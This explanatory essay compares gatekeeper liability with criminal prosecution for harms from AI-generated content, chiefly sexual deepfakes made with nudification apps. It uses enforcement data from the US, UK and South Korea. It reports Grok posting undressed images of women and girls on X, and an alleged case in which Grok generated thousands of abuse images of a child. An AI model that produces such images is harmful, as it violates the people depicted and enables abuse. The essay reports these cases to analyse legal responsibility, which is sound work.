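# Gatekeeper liability versus public enforcement for harms from AI-generated content

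## Who can be held responsible when AI-generated content causes harm?

Gatekeeper liability and public enforcement are two legal responses to unlawful content made with artificial intelligence, such as a sexual deepfake or a fake video of a celebrity recommending a fraudulent investment. Public enforcement is action by prosecutors, police or regulators. Its criminal part, public prosecution, targets the primary wrongdoer, the person who makes or spreads the content. Gatekeeper liability is a legal penalty or duty to pay imposed on a party that did not commit the wrong but could have prevented it by withholding or controlling a service the wrongdoer needed. Reinier Kraakman set out the theory in 1986 with lawyers and accountants in mind. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) applies it to the internet, where wrongdoers were often hard to find and judgment-proof, meaning unable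 to pay the damages they would owe.

Suppose a 19-year-old student copies a photograph of a classmate, also 19, from her social media page. He pays a few dollars to run it through a nudification app on his phone, which turns photographs of clothed people into realistic nude images. He posts the resulting image on a social network, where other students see it before she does. Real victims are often younger. Focal News' *Union County Mothers Speak Out After AI-Generated Nude Images of Their Daughters* (2026) describes two girls, aged 13 and 14, whose classmates made nude images of them from a softball photograph and passed the images around their middle school.

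### The chain of parties

The student committed the act, but he had help from several companies. A model provider developed the AI model or offers it to users. Another firm built the app on that model, an app store distributed it, and a payment firm processed his payment. The social network is a host platform, which stores and displays what its users upload. A search engine may have led him to the app and may now lead others to the picture.

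| Party | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Who is in the photograph, and that she did not agree | Everything, until he posts; afterwards only his own copies |
| Model provider | The photograph, the request and the result, if the model runs on its servers | The request, or the app's access to the model |
| App built on the model | The photograph, the request, the result and the student's account | The request, or the student's use of the app |
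| App store | The app's description, its ranking and complaints about it | New downloads from that store |
| Payment firm | The seller, the buyer and the amount | The app's income through that firm |
| Host platform | The posted picture, the caption, the account and any complaint | Display on its own service, and repeat uploads |
| Search engine | Web pages, and the words people search for | The route from a search to the app or the picture |

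Only the student and the classmate know for certain that she did not consent. None of the companies can observe this, although the owner of an app advertised as a way to undress women can make a fair guess. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe a similar split of knowledge in AI supply chains generally. The developer knows a model's weaknesses but not how people will use it, while the user knows the purpose but may not know the weaknesses. They conclude that putting the whole burden on one party would make that party answer for matters outside its knowledge and control.

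How much a model provider sees of users' requests depends on where the model runs. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it outside the developer's control, so the developer generally cannot see what users request. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which this matters. The defendants are SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, and Stability AI, which releases the open-weight image generator Stable Diffusion. A provider that does see requests may still do little about them. According to the complaint, the stepfather of a Wyoming woman used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images and videos of her from one photograph taken when she was about eleven. The complaint alleges that SpaceXAI sent only one report about her to the national clearinghouse for child sexual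 abuse material, and that the report omitted the images and the man's IP address. SpaceXAI did not respond to a request for comment.

App stores and payment firms never handle the AI-generated image, but they can stop doing business with the app that makes it. Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, argues that this gives large firms a power over smaller ones that auditors lack, because a company can replace a strict auditor, but losing a crucial business partner may ruin it. Large firms don't always use this power. Apple and Google both ban nudification apps, but Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026) found that their stores still approved some and at times steered users to them. IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans* reports that the apps in that investigation had 483 million downloads and more than $122 million in lifetime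 revenue, of which Apple and Google take a cut.

Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, map a longer chain of eleven kinds of technology, including training datasets, advertising platforms and web hosting. An audit they cite found Amazon and Cloudflare supplying hosting or content delivery to 62 of 85 nudification websites. One company's withdrawal can close a site, as happened in May 2025 to a notorious site for sexual deepfakes, with over 650,000 users, after a service provider cut it off. It can also achieve very little, as when Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that depict real people and users re-posted more than 5,000 of them on a rival site.

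Sometimes a single company fills most of the roles in the chain. In late December 2025, users of the social network X asked the chatbot Grok to undress women and girls in photos, and it posted the results in the comments. The same corporate group had built the model, offered the chatbot and hosted the pictures.

### How plainly the illegality shows

A gatekeeper can act quickly on content that is unlawful on its face. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (Council of the EU, 2022), content is "manifestly illegal" when a layperson can tell that it is illegal without substantive analysis. The main harms from AI-generated content differ a good deal in how evident their illegality is.

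Child sexual abuse material comes closest to meeting it. According to the *Illegal Content Judgements Guidance* (2026), which the British communications regulator Ofcom wrote for online services, the most important question is whether the person in the image appears to be under 18. A realistic AI-generated image is treated the same way as a photograph. If the classmate had been sixteen, the student's picture would have belonged to this category.

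The case is harder if she is nineteen. Intimate-image abuse means making or sharing real or synthetic sexual images of a person without consent, and a picture made with consent looks the same as one made without it. Under Ofcom's approach, a user's report that someone posted the image without consent is normally reason enough for a service to treat it as illegal, unless there is evidence to the contrary.

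Impersonation fraud uses a cloned voice or face to obtain money. A good fake of a celebrity endorsing an investment looks just like a real endorsement, so to tell them apart the host platform would need to know whether the celebrity took part and whether the investment exists. Ofcom's *Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation Annexes 9 to 11* therefore tie the judgement about a paid advertisement to the information reasonably available to the service. Defamation, a false statement that damages someone's reputation, is harder for a gatekeeper to police because truth is normally a defence. Zittrain points out that an online service policing defamation would have to assess the truth of whatever its users post.

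Electoral deception, such as an invented video of a candidate, is probably the least clear-cut of all. The same clip may be satire on one page and an attempt to mislead voters on another, and many political falsehoods break no law. Whether a law applies may also depend on facts outside the clip. The British offence of foreign interference, for instance, requires a link to a foreign power.

Under the UK's Online Safety Act, a service must judge whether there are "reasonable grounds to infer" that the elements of an offence are present and that no defence applies. Ofcom notes that this is a lower threshold than the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. The social network may therefore have to remove the student's picture even if the evidence would not be enough to convict him.

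### Who bears the duty, and who enforces it

Arguments about these harms often confuse the question of who bears the legal duty (the primary wrongdoer or a gatekeeper) with the question of who enforces it (a public authority or a private claimant). The answers can combine in any way. For example, a regulator that fines a social network is using public enforcement to impose gatekeeper liability.

| | A public authority enforces | A private claimant enforces |
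|---|---|---|
| **The primary wrongdoer bears the duty** | Prosecutors charge the student | The classmate sues the student for damages |
| **A gatekeeper bears the duty** | A regulator fines the social network for failing to remove such pictures | The classmate sends the social network a takedown request, or sues the network, the app or the model provider |

Prosecutors do bring such cases. Littlehales (2026), in *Teen boy used AI to create sexually explicit images of their daughters*, reports several sexual exploitation charges against a teenager over AI-altered images of teenage girls, and the boys in the softball case face juvenile charges. American state laws focus on people like these boys. Ding and colleagues read 63 state laws on sexual deepfakes and found only five that explicitly target technology companies. One of the five, in Arkansas, allows public enforcement against a gatekeeper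 by letting the state attorney general sue the provider of an image generator. Another, in New York, allows private enforcement, since a victim can seek a court order requiring a website to remove the images.

Britain has gone further with regulation. In a statement on WiredGov, Ofcom recommends that platforms compare uploads with a database of digital fingerprints of known intimate images. This recommendation accompanies a new ban on nudification tools and a 48-hour removal rule. Some schemes combine action by victims with public enforcement. Under the US Take It Down Act, the victim sends the removal request and a federal agency punishes a platform that ignores it.

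A duty on the gatekeeper need not release the user from liability. The Digital Services Act leaves people who misuse a platform liable for damages. Its recital 27, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Liability of providers of intermediary services*, states that lawmakers should not tackle illegal content by focusing solely on the liability of intermediaries.

### Standards of liability

The law must also decide what a defendant must have known, intended or neglected, if anything, to be liable. Under strict liability, the app's owner would be liable for the classmate's picture however careful it had been. Under negligence, it would be liable only if it had failed to take a precaution that a reasonable company would have taken, such as rejecting requests to undress people. Under knowledge-based liability, the social network would be liable only if it knew of the picture, or had reason to know,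 and left it up. Under intent-based liability, the app's owner would be liable only if it intended its customers to make such pictures or, in some legal systems, foresaw that they would and accepted it. Under a regulatory duty of care, the social network must run proportionate systems for preventing and removing such pictures, and a regulator can fine it for poor systems regardless of what happened to this picture.

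The choice of liability standard can decide a case, as two early American defamation suits against online services, recounted by Zittrain, show. In 1991 a court treated CompuServe as a distributor, like a bookshop, which is liable only if it knows or has reason to know of the defamation, and CompuServe won. In 1995 another court held that Prodigy was a publisher, like a newspaper, because it screened its users' messages, and so was legally responsible for what they wrote.

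Recent state laws on image generators differ in the same way. Tennessee's applies to someone who knowingly makes or distributes software "designed for the purpose" of creating the forbidden material. Arkansas's applies to a provider if someone used its technology to create a deepfake and it had no reasonable safeguards. Ding and colleagues observe that a nudification app nobody has yet used could fall under the first law but not the second. The reverse could be true of a general-purpose image model. If the student's app runs on one, the model's developer could plausibly say in Tennessee that it designed the model for something else, but in Arkansas it would have to rely on its safeguards. Minnesota's law of May 2026 forbids the owner of a website or app to let users nudify an image at all.

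### When a model provider is more than a gatekeeper

The social network stores a picture that the student gave it, whereas the model provider's system composed the nude picture from a clothed photograph and an instruction. Legal protections for online services mostly assume that a user supplied the content. The proposal for the Digital Services Act, as it appears in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825*, defines hosting as the storage of information "provided by, and at the request of" a user, which is a poor description of a picture that the service itself produced. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that one statutory safe harbour, which protects a service from liability if it meets stated conditions, is unlikely to cover an operator whose model composes the statement at issue. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) argues that providers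 must bear some legal responsibility for their language models' output. It also warns that courts took over a decade to define the liability of search engines and may take as long to do so for language models.

But the student chose the victim and asked for her to be naked, and criminal law gives that choice great weight. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026), co-written by a Bavarian cybercrime prosecutor, concludes that under German law on child sexual abuse material, the main offender is generally the user. The individuals responsible for the model may be liable for supporting the offence if they acted with intent. Their liability can depend on how well they moderated content and whether they built in features for sharing the results. German criminal law does not apply to companies as such.

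The case for calling the provider the wrongdoer is strongest when no user did anything wrong. Suppose someone asks a chatbot an innocent question about the classmate and it invents a criminal conviction. Here the provider had no wrongdoer to stop, so if anyone defamed her, the provider did. The nude picture falls between this case and ordinary hosting. A model provider is a gatekeeper insofar as the complaint is that it failed to withhold its model from the student. It begins to look like an author when its own running system composed the unlawful content, and the less of that content the student specified, the more it looks like one. Courts have only begun to rule on where the line between gatekeeper and author falls.

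The plaintiffs suing SpaceXAI and Stability AI accuse the companies both of producing child sexual abuse material, which is a wrongdoer's act, and of negligence and defective design. In the Tennessee part of the case, WPLN reports that the perpetrator used neither Grok's chatbot nor X, but an app that allegedly ran on xAI's model. SFist (2026) reports a further allegation that xAI licensed its technology to outside developers in a way that let it distance itself from liability. The plaintiffs' law firm, Lieff Cabraser (2026), alleges that xAI's own servers produced the images that those apps' customers requested. If so, xAI's machines composed the images even though the company never dealt with the perpetrator. By contrast, when someone else runs a downloaded copy of Stability AI's model, the company composes nothing. The plaintiffs allege that it could have restricted its newer models before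 release and chose not to, which is a claim against a gatekeeper. Stability AI says that it has "implemented robust safeguards".

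## How well does prosecuting the people who make and share the content work?

The student who posted a fake nude picture of his classmate is the obvious person to punish. He chose her, he knew she had not agreed, and he could have prevented the harm by not posting it. Prosecuting him may be right even if it deters no one else. But lawmakers who pass laws against sexual deepfakes also want to deter other people, and economists have a simple model of when the threat of punishment does that.

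### The arithmetic of deterrence

Gary Becker set out the economic theory of deterrence in 1968, and A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell developed it in later work. In the model, an offender weighs his gain from the offence against the punishment he expects, which is the size of the sanction multiplied by the chance of receiving it. Let *h* be the harm, *p* the probability of conviction and *s* the sanction, all in money terms except *p*. The sanction deters fully when

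*p* × *s* = *h*, or equivalently *s* = *h* / *p*.

At that level the offender bears, on average, the whole cost that he imposes on others.

Suppose the student's picture does $20,000 of harm and he has a 2% chance of conviction. The sanction would have to be worth $20,000 / 0.02 = $1,000,000, which very few offenders could pay. If he has $5,000 in savings, a court can take no more than that, and the expected fine is $100. Catching more people would not close the gap, because even if he were certain to be fined, $5,000 is only a quarter of the harm.

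A sanction much smaller than the million dollars needed to make him bear the harm may be enough to deter him. If the picture is worth only $50 of amusement to him, any expected punishment above $50 should deter him. At a 2% chance of conviction, that means a sanction worth a little over $2,500. In theory, then, the threat of prosecution should work better on a bored teenager than on a man who sells deepfakes for a living.

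All of this assumes that the offender has some idea of *p* and *s*, because even a large penalty can't deter someone who never thinks of it. The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (2026) reports a talk by Cho Seung-no, who leads a cybercrime team in the Seoul police. He said that many young suspects treated deepfakes as entertainment to share among friends, and claimed not to have realised that making them was a serious offence.

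### What prison adds

Prison can deter people who have no money to pay a fine. Polinsky and Shavell advise using fines as far as the offender's wealth allows before turning to prison, because prison is expensive for everyone else too. Suppose an adult would regard a year in prison as equivalent to losing $100,000. The million-dollar sanction would then be ten years in prison. The Take It Down Act, the American federal law on intimate images, sets a maximum of two years when the victim is an adult. At a 2% chance of conviction, the expected penalty from a two-year sentence is equivalent to $4,000, a fifth of the $20,000 harm. Matching the harm without longer sentences would require a 10% chance of conviction. Raising that chance is probably better than lengthening sentences, since people tend to care less about the eighth year of a sentence than about the first.

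Prison is poorly suited to this offence because so many of the offenders are children. In South Korea, which has by far the most experience of policing sexual deepfakes, teenagers made up 59% of the suspects in deepfake cases during the latest yearly police campaign (김, 2026, *아동 성착취물 2000개가 PC 안에…경찰, 사이버성폭력 사범 3430명 무더기 검거*). Korean law exempts children under 14 from criminal punishment. In July 2026, police caught eight middle-school boys who had made and shared deepfakes of ten girls at their school. They sent four of the boys to prosecutors and the other four, who were too young for criminal punishment, to a juvenile court (서울신문, 2026, *같은 학교 여학생 사진으로 음란물 제작…중학생 8명 송치*).

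Few people would want to imprison a 13-year-old for years to deter other 13-year-olds, and juvenile courts exist largely to avoid doing so. As a result, the sanction *s* is smallest for the age group that commits the offence most.

### What the offences cover

President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on May 19, 2025, and its criminal part, unlike its removal duties for platforms, took effect at once. The National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026) sets out what prosecutors have to prove. The Act applies to a "digital forgery", an intimate image of an identifiable person that someone made with AI or other technology and that a reasonable viewer could not tell from a real one. When the person is an adult, the prosecution must show that:

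- the defendant knowingly published the forgery;
- the person depicted did not consent to its publication;
- she had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting;
- the image is not a matter of public concern;
- publication caused harm, or the defendant intended it to. Psychological, financial and reputational harm all count.

When the image shows a minor, prosecutors need to prove only that the defendant knowingly published it and intended either to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child or to arouse or gratify someone's sexual desire. The maximum sentence rises to three years, according to Daily Citizen's *Feds Convict First Person for Crimes Under 'Take It Down' Act*. Threatening to publish an image is also a crime if done to intimidate, coerce, extort or cause distress.

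The 19-year-old student fits the adult offence fairly well, since he posted a realistic picture of a woman without her consent and it hurt her. If he had kept the picture on his phone, the Act would not have applied, because he would have published nothing. Some state laws go further. In 2023, for example, Texas made it an offence to produce or distribute a sexual deepfake video of someone without their consent.

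*Intimate Image Abuse Research Reveals Rising Reports but Low Charge Rates*, by Jones for the domestic abuse charity Refuge, describes how Britain widened its offences in stages. The 2015 offence covered only people who disclosed a private sexual image intending to cause distress. Parliament added threats to disclose such images in 2021. The Online Safety Act 2023 then created a basic offence of sharing an intimate image without consent, which requires no proof of intent to cause distress and expressly covers digitally altered images. In early 2026 it became a crime to create a sexual deepfake of someone without consent, or to ask another person to create one, so in Britain the student would now commit an offence before he posted anything.

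### American cases so far

James Strahler of Ohio was the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act. Prosecutors charged him on June 23, 2025, five weeks after the Act became law, A&E reports. Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) reports that he had used dozens of AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on his phone to make over 700 illicit images for a website dedicated to child sexual abuse material. He pleaded guilty in April 2026 to three federal crimes, which The Washington Times (2026) lists as cyberstalking, producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse, and publishing digital forgeries. In September a judge sentenced him to 15 years.

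404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports that his crimes included threats of violence and that his devices held over 3,000 abuse images, some real and some made with AI. His 15-year sentence is therefore a poor guide to what someone like the student would face. The Act's maximum of two or three years per offence accounts for little of that sentence.

The case against two men arrested in New York in May 2026 is closer to a pure test of the Act. The US Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* alleges that Cornelius Shannon and Arturo Hernandez posted thousands of images and videos that appeared to show real people naked or having sex. The victims included actresses, politicians and people the men knew. Fortune (2026) reports that the material drew millions of views and that each man faces up to two years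 in prison.

Federal prosecutors also still use older laws, some of which carry heavier penalties. In June 2026 they charged a New York man with cyberstalking over AI-generated nude images, in a case the US Department of Justice (2026) announced from Georgia. A Utah man was sentenced to five years in prison in September for possessing digitally altered sexual images of children, according to the US Department of Justice's *Washington County Man Sentenced to Five Years’ Imprisonment* (2026). Strahler would also have faced a long sentence without the Take It Down Act. The Act adds a federal offence that covers cases like the student's, with an adult victim and no stalking.

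### Where cases fail: the British figures

The best statistics on how these cases fail come from England and Wales. Refuge asked all 43 police forces, through freedom of information requests, what had happened to reports of intimate-image abuse between July 2021 and February 2026. Jones analysed the 25 forces that gave usable breakdowns, which do not include London's Metropolitan Police. The figures combine real and synthetic images.

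| What happened | Offences | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Police charged or summonsed someone | 1,047 | 4.8% |
| Police knew the suspect, but the victim withdrew or could not support the case | 6,848 | 31.3% |
| Police knew the suspect and the victim supported the case, but there were problems with the evidence | 5,417 | 24.7% |
| Anything else, including cases still open | 8,593 | 39.2% |
| **Total** | **21,905** | **100%** |

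The police had identified a suspect in most of these cases, although some online offenders do escape because nobody can find them. Only about 8% of the cases with a known suspect led to a charge. Many intimate images come from a partner or former partner, so the victim often knows who is responsible. That would also be true of most deepfakes made by classmates, though not of those made by strangers.

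Victims withdraw for several reasons, in the experience of Refuge's staff. Some fear retaliation from a former partner. Others dislike the thought of several officers looking at the images, or meet an officer who tells them that they should not have shared the pictures in the first place. (A woman whose picture is a deepfake shared nothing, so that last reproach makes even less sense in her case.)

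The evidence problems stem partly from how police spend their time. Victims often don't have copies of the images, and Refuge's staff say some police were slow to seize the suspect's phone or invited him to a voluntary interview first, which gave him time to delete material. In some cases police returned the suspect's device with the images still on it.

Recorded offences rose from 4,058 in the year to June 2022 to 5,151 in the year to June 2025, while charges went from 236 to 233. Limited capacity among police and prosecutors would explain this pattern. If so, a new offence will mostly add to the backlog unless it comes with more funding. Differences between forces suggest that police practice matters too, with Cheshire charging someone in 10.4% of cases and Devon and Cornwall in 3.0%.

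These rates are low, but rates for other crimes are not high either. *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* gives a charge rate of 13.0% for offences involving a knife and 7.5% for equivalent offences without one. The intimate-image figure may also rise as police finish recent cases, but it covers only reported offences. If two in five victims went to the police and every charge led to a conviction, the chance of conviction would be about 1.9%, so the 2% in the worked example is plausible.

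### Proving intent and crossing borders

Intent used to be a serious obstacle to prosecution. Under Britain's 2015 law, someone who posted a picture as a joke could have had a defence. South Korea's law had a similar gap because it covered only fakes created "for the purpose of dissemination", according to NPR's *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes* (2024). The National Assembly removed that requirement in autumn 2024 and also made it a crime to possess or watch such material. The American offence still involves intent, but when the victim is an adult, prosecutors can prove actual harm instead.

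The border problem is harder for legislators to fix. The Korea Times reports that Korean police sent 26,697 data requests to foreign messaging services and platforms and received answers to about 15,466 (58%). Korea has not joined the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cooperation against cybercrime, although the Council of Europe invited it in 2023. Cooperation between countries can produce good results. In 2026 American authorities seized CFAKE.com, a site of fake nude pictures of famous women, and US Department of Justice officials presented the seizure as a victory for the Take It Down Act. The Council of Europe's *Domain names publishing nude digital forgeries of famous women seized* (2026) credits the treaty's tools for preserving and sharing evidence, and mentions arrests across the United States, France and Italy.

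### South Korea's campaign

South Korea has tested mass prosecution more thoroughly than any other country. Enforcement was weak at first. NPR reports that police made arrests in 48% of cases of fake sexual material in 2023, and that about half of the defendants who went to trial received suspended sentences. After a public outcry, police began a special campaign on August 28, 2024.

Arrests rose quickly. Police caught 267 people between January and the start of the campaign, and another 963 in the seven months after it started, according to 설 in *Police crack down on teen deepfake crimes*. People in their teens and twenties made up 93% of the 963. Financial News reports that police recorded 1,827 deepfake sexual offences during the 2025 campaign and solved 1,462 of them, a clearance rate of 80%. That figure may not cover quite the same offences as the 48% for 2023, but differences in counting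 alone are unlikely to explain such a large improvement.

The latest campaign ran from November 17, 2025 to October 31, 2026 and covered all online sexual offences. 김 reports 3,430 arrests, with 148 people held in custody. Police opened 879 undercover investigations, more than three times as many as the year before. In one case, they arrested a man who had advertised on social media that he would turn photographs of people's acquaintances into sexual deepfakes, and then arrested 112 of his customers, all men.

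Simple cases can move quickly. The Asia Business Daily's *Teenager Referred to Prosecutors for Producing and Distributing Deepfake Sexual Crime Content* (2026) describes a high-school student who allegedly made and shared deepfakes of three classmates in May. By July 22, police had examined his phone and passed the case to prosecutors, and his school had reportedly ordered him to transfer.

A determined police force can therefore find most of the offenders it looks for, so the British figures need not be the norm, at least up to the point of arrest. But Korean police count arrests rather than convictions, and the arrest of a 15-year-old may have quite mild consequences.

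### Did the offence become less common?

Arrests and convictions are evidence that the law can reach offenders, but not that it deters other people. The Korean figures show how hard deterrence is to establish.

Reports to the police rose from an average of 1.85 a day before the campaign to 12.66 a day in its first four weeks, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Deepfake Sexual Crimes Reported at an Average of 12.66 Cases per Day*. This was probably because the police had begun asking victims to come forward, rather than because deepfakes had become seven times as common. Reports then fell from 17.57 a day in the second week of September to 2.86 a day in late October, as The Korea Times (2024) reports. Deterrence would explain that fall, but so would the end of the publicity and of a backlog of old cases.

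The most encouraging evidence is that police recorded 1,176 deepfake sexual offences from January to October 2026, down about 27% from 1,603 in the same months of 2025. 김 reports that police attribute the fall partly to tougher punishment and partly to the government's wider response. This comparison is better than the one from 2024 because the campaign was under way in both years and the broader law was already in force.

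But a second count, the number of deepfake sex videos sent to the Korean media regulator for review, points the other way. The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026) reports 7,187 videos in 2023, 23,109 in 2024, 15,808 in 2025 and 17,378 in the first eight months of 2026. The 2026 figure averages about 2,170 a month, which is 65% above the monthly average for 2025 and also higher than the average for 2024.

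Both counts could be accurate. One person can produce hundreds of videos, and strangers can upload the same video many times, often to foreign sites beyond the reach of Korean police. The campaign may have deterred many Korean teenagers while foreign sites and a few prolific offenders carried on. It's also possible that victims have become less willing to go to the police. A repeated survey asking a random sample of students whether anyone had made a deepfake of them would help to settle the question, because it would not depend on anyone filing a report.

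Some people will offend however likely they are to be caught. Jung (2026), in *Police officer arrested over AI-generated sexual deepfakes*, describes a serving officer in Seoul who allegedly made more than 400 explicit deepfakes of people he knew. He allegedly continued for over two years, through most of the national campaign, until officers from another force arrested him in September 2026.

There is no useful evidence yet on deterrence in the United States. A court imposed the first sentence under the Take It Down Act only a few months ago, and a handful of prosecutions in such a large country would barely change anyone's estimate of *p*.

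### Impersonation fraud

Fraud with a cloned voice or face is in some ways easier to prosecute. The offender is usually an adult, the loss can be measured in dollars, and asking strangers for money in someone else's name is good evidence of intent. Ordinary fraud law already covers it. The US Department of Justice's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison* (2026) describes a Florida man who used AI to mimic a popular online streamer's voice and defrauded investors of about $260,000 in cryptocurrency.

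This offender stands to gain a lot, so a small expected punishment will not deter him. If the chance of conviction is 2%, a sanction would have to be worth $13 million for the expected punishment to match a $260,000 loss, and an order to repay all the money would cost him only $5,200 on average. He also has good reason to work from a country that won't extradite him, which a boy with a grudge against a classmate generally cannot do. American prosecutors could easily reach the Florida man, but most people who run scam operations from abroad are harder to reach.

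### What prosecution does well

Besides deterring people, prosecution can establish facts that companies cannot. A criminal court must be sure beyond reasonable doubt before it convicts. In the student's case, the most important fact is whether the classmate consented, which no company in the chain can observe. A court can question her under oath, and police can search the student's phone. Such searches often turn up more than the original complaint, as they did with Strahler.

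A conviction also publicly puts the blame on the person who deserves it, in the name of the whole community. This matters because officials have tended to play down the offence. An expert told NPR that Korean judges often regard the damage as less severe than that of sexual violence involving physical contact. A prison sentence also stops a prolific offender while it lasts, whether or not it deters anyone else.

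Prosecution also leaves lawful speakers almost entirely alone. A case against the student doesn't remove anyone else's satire or art, though prosecutors may choose their targets unfairly. The Take It Down Act's criminal offence excludes matters of public concern and fakes that no reasonable viewer would mistake for real. If prosecutors misjudge a case, the defendant has a lawyer and a trial before any punishment.

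The classmate may care more about getting the picture off the internet. Strahler's case took about 15 months from charge to sentence, even with a guilty plea, and a conviction does not delete copies on other people's phones or on foreign websites. An official from the Korean media regulator told the forum covered by The Korea Times that overseas sites rarely comply when it asks them to remove such material, and the regulator has no practical way to make them.

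## When does it make economic sense to hold a gatekeeper liable?

The student can't pay for the harm his picture did, and convicting him doesn't take it down. The social network could pay and remove the picture, but that alone is a poor reason to make it liable. Almost any company could prevent some wrongdoing if it spent enough, and its honest customers would bear part of the cost. Economists and lawyers have tried to work out when liability is worth that cost, from Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) to Hua and Spier's *Holding Platforms Liable* (2025), which models an online platform mathematically.

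### Kraakman's four conditions

Kraakman proposed four conditions for gatekeeper liability, which Zittrain quotes:

- the misconduct is serious and "practicable penalties cannot deter" it;
- private incentives to stop it are missing or inadequate;
- the gatekeeper can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever alternatives the market offers him;
- legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect it at a reasonable cost.

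Penalties are more likely to deter the student than someone who sells deepfakes from abroad, so the case for gatekeeper liability is stronger when the offenders are commercial or foreign. This applies to both the social network and the model provider.

Both companies have fairly weak private incentives to prevent harm. The social network doesn't want to upset its advertisers, but it loses almost nothing when one classmate is unhappy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that an American platform, which the law largely shields from liability, governs its content only as far as it must to keep advertisers and protect its reputation. The model provider may even have an incentive to allow the harm. If it charges the nudification app for each image, it earns a little from every picture the app makes, and only the risk of a scandal discourages it.

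Reliable prevention is easier for the social network than for the model provider. The network can remove the picture from its own service completely, and the student can't easily switch to another service, because he wants his classmates to see it. He can still send it to a group chat, though. A model provider that refuses his request prevents nothing if he gets the same picture from a rival app or an open-weight model. Its refusal matters more if the alternatives are expensive or hard to use, since he may not bother with them.

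Detection, however, is cheaper for the provider, because an instruction to undress someone leaves little to investigate. The social network would have to find the picture among all its users' uploads and then judge whether the person shown had consented, though its costs fall sharply once the classmate complains. For impersonation fraud, detection may be cheaper for the host platform. A request to read a script in a certain voice can look innocent to the provider, while the platform sees the finished investment advertisement, the link in it and the advertiser's account.

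Kraakman also counted the costs to innocent third parties, and he distinguished several jobs that the law can give a gatekeeper. As Zittrain explains them, a whistleblower reports wrongdoing to the authorities, a bouncer turns away people who fail a simple test, and a chaperone watches its clients closely over a long relationship. Software can do a bouncer's job cheaply by comparing uploads with a database of known abuse images. Deciding whether a video defames a politician is a job for a chaperone, but a social network knows far less about its users than an accountant knows about a client.

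Meeting all the conditions may not be enough. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), which deals with corporate wrongdoing, argues that the law should add gatekeeper liability only if the combination deters more cost-effectively than the alternatives, including direct liability for the individuals and firms responsible. It concludes that this is difficult, if not impossible, to show. For deepfakes, the comparison would require estimates of at least the costs of more policing and more moderation, and the harm each would prevent.

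### Wrongdoers who can't pay

The main economic reason to hold a gatekeeper liable is that the wrongdoer is often judgment-proof, meaning he has too little money to pay for the harm he causes. Hua and Spier credit Steven Shavell with the first rigorous treatment of this problem, in 1986. People with few assets take too little care and engage in risky activities too often, because they can't lose more than they own. Suppose the company behind a small nudification app has $50,000 in the bank, and a $100,000 filter would prevent $1 million of harm. The filter would save society $900,000 on net, but the company won't buy it, because a court can take at most $50,000.

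Holding a wealthier partner liable can restore the incentive to prevent harm when the wrongdoer cannot pay. *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman, 1998) surveys the economics of making employers pay for their employees' wrongs. An employer that faces the full cost has a reason to supervise its workers, and to do less of the risky work if supervision fails. The same reasoning applies to a company that supplies an app's model, if that company can pay damages. A start-up with a popular model but little cash may be as judgment-proof as its customers.

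*Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* (Lichtman and Posner, 2004) sets out when the law needs to intervene. The paper is about whether internet service providers, as gatekeepers, should be liable for computer viruses, but it starts with the example of a delivery driver. If the driver is easy to identify and can pay for any accident, it hardly matters whether the law holds him or his employer liable, because the two can divide the cost by contract and have every reason to choose the cheapest way of preventing accidents. The legal rule matters if the driver can't pay, if nobody can identify him, or if the parties can't practically make a contract.

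The student's case fails this test badly. The social network could require him, in its user agreement, to reimburse it for any harm, but he has only $5,000. The classmate has no contract with the app or the model provider, and she could not have negotiated one with every company whose software might be used to make a fake nude image of her.

Lichtman and Posner then identify two factors that favour holding an intermediary liable. One is control, meaning that the intermediary is well placed to detect or deter the wrong. The other is what economists call the activity level. Even a company that can't prevent a harm may be doing too much of the business that leads to it, and liability forces it to include the harm in its costs. A retailer that pays for its drivers' accidents will charge more for deliveries and make fewer of them. A model provider that paid for the harm done with its photo-editing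 feature might similarly raise the price, restrict the feature to verified adults or drop it.

They say these factors do not settle the matter. A telephone company could deter crank calls by monitoring its customers' calling patterns, but almost nobody wants it to, because monitoring would reduce privacy and disrupt legitimate calls. They also suggest asking whether the private party can influence the wrongdoer better than the state can. An employer could fine a worker for fighting in a bar, but the state can fine him just as easily and can also imprison him. By this test, the social network has no special advantage in punishing the student, but it can delete his picture within minutes.

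Some companies deliberately set themselves up to have no control. Lichtman and Posner complain that courts too often accept this excuse, as when a taxi business makes each cab a separate corporation. It would be fair to be just as suspicious of a model provider that licensed its technology to outside developers to avoid learning what they did with it. An open-weight release is harder to judge because it also removes the developer's control but has large benefits for honest users.

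### Hua and Spier's model

Under specific assumptions, Hua and Spier's model can be used to calculate precisely how much liability a platform should face. It concerns firms that pay a platform to reach its users, so it fits a fraudulent advertisement better than it fits the student's picture.

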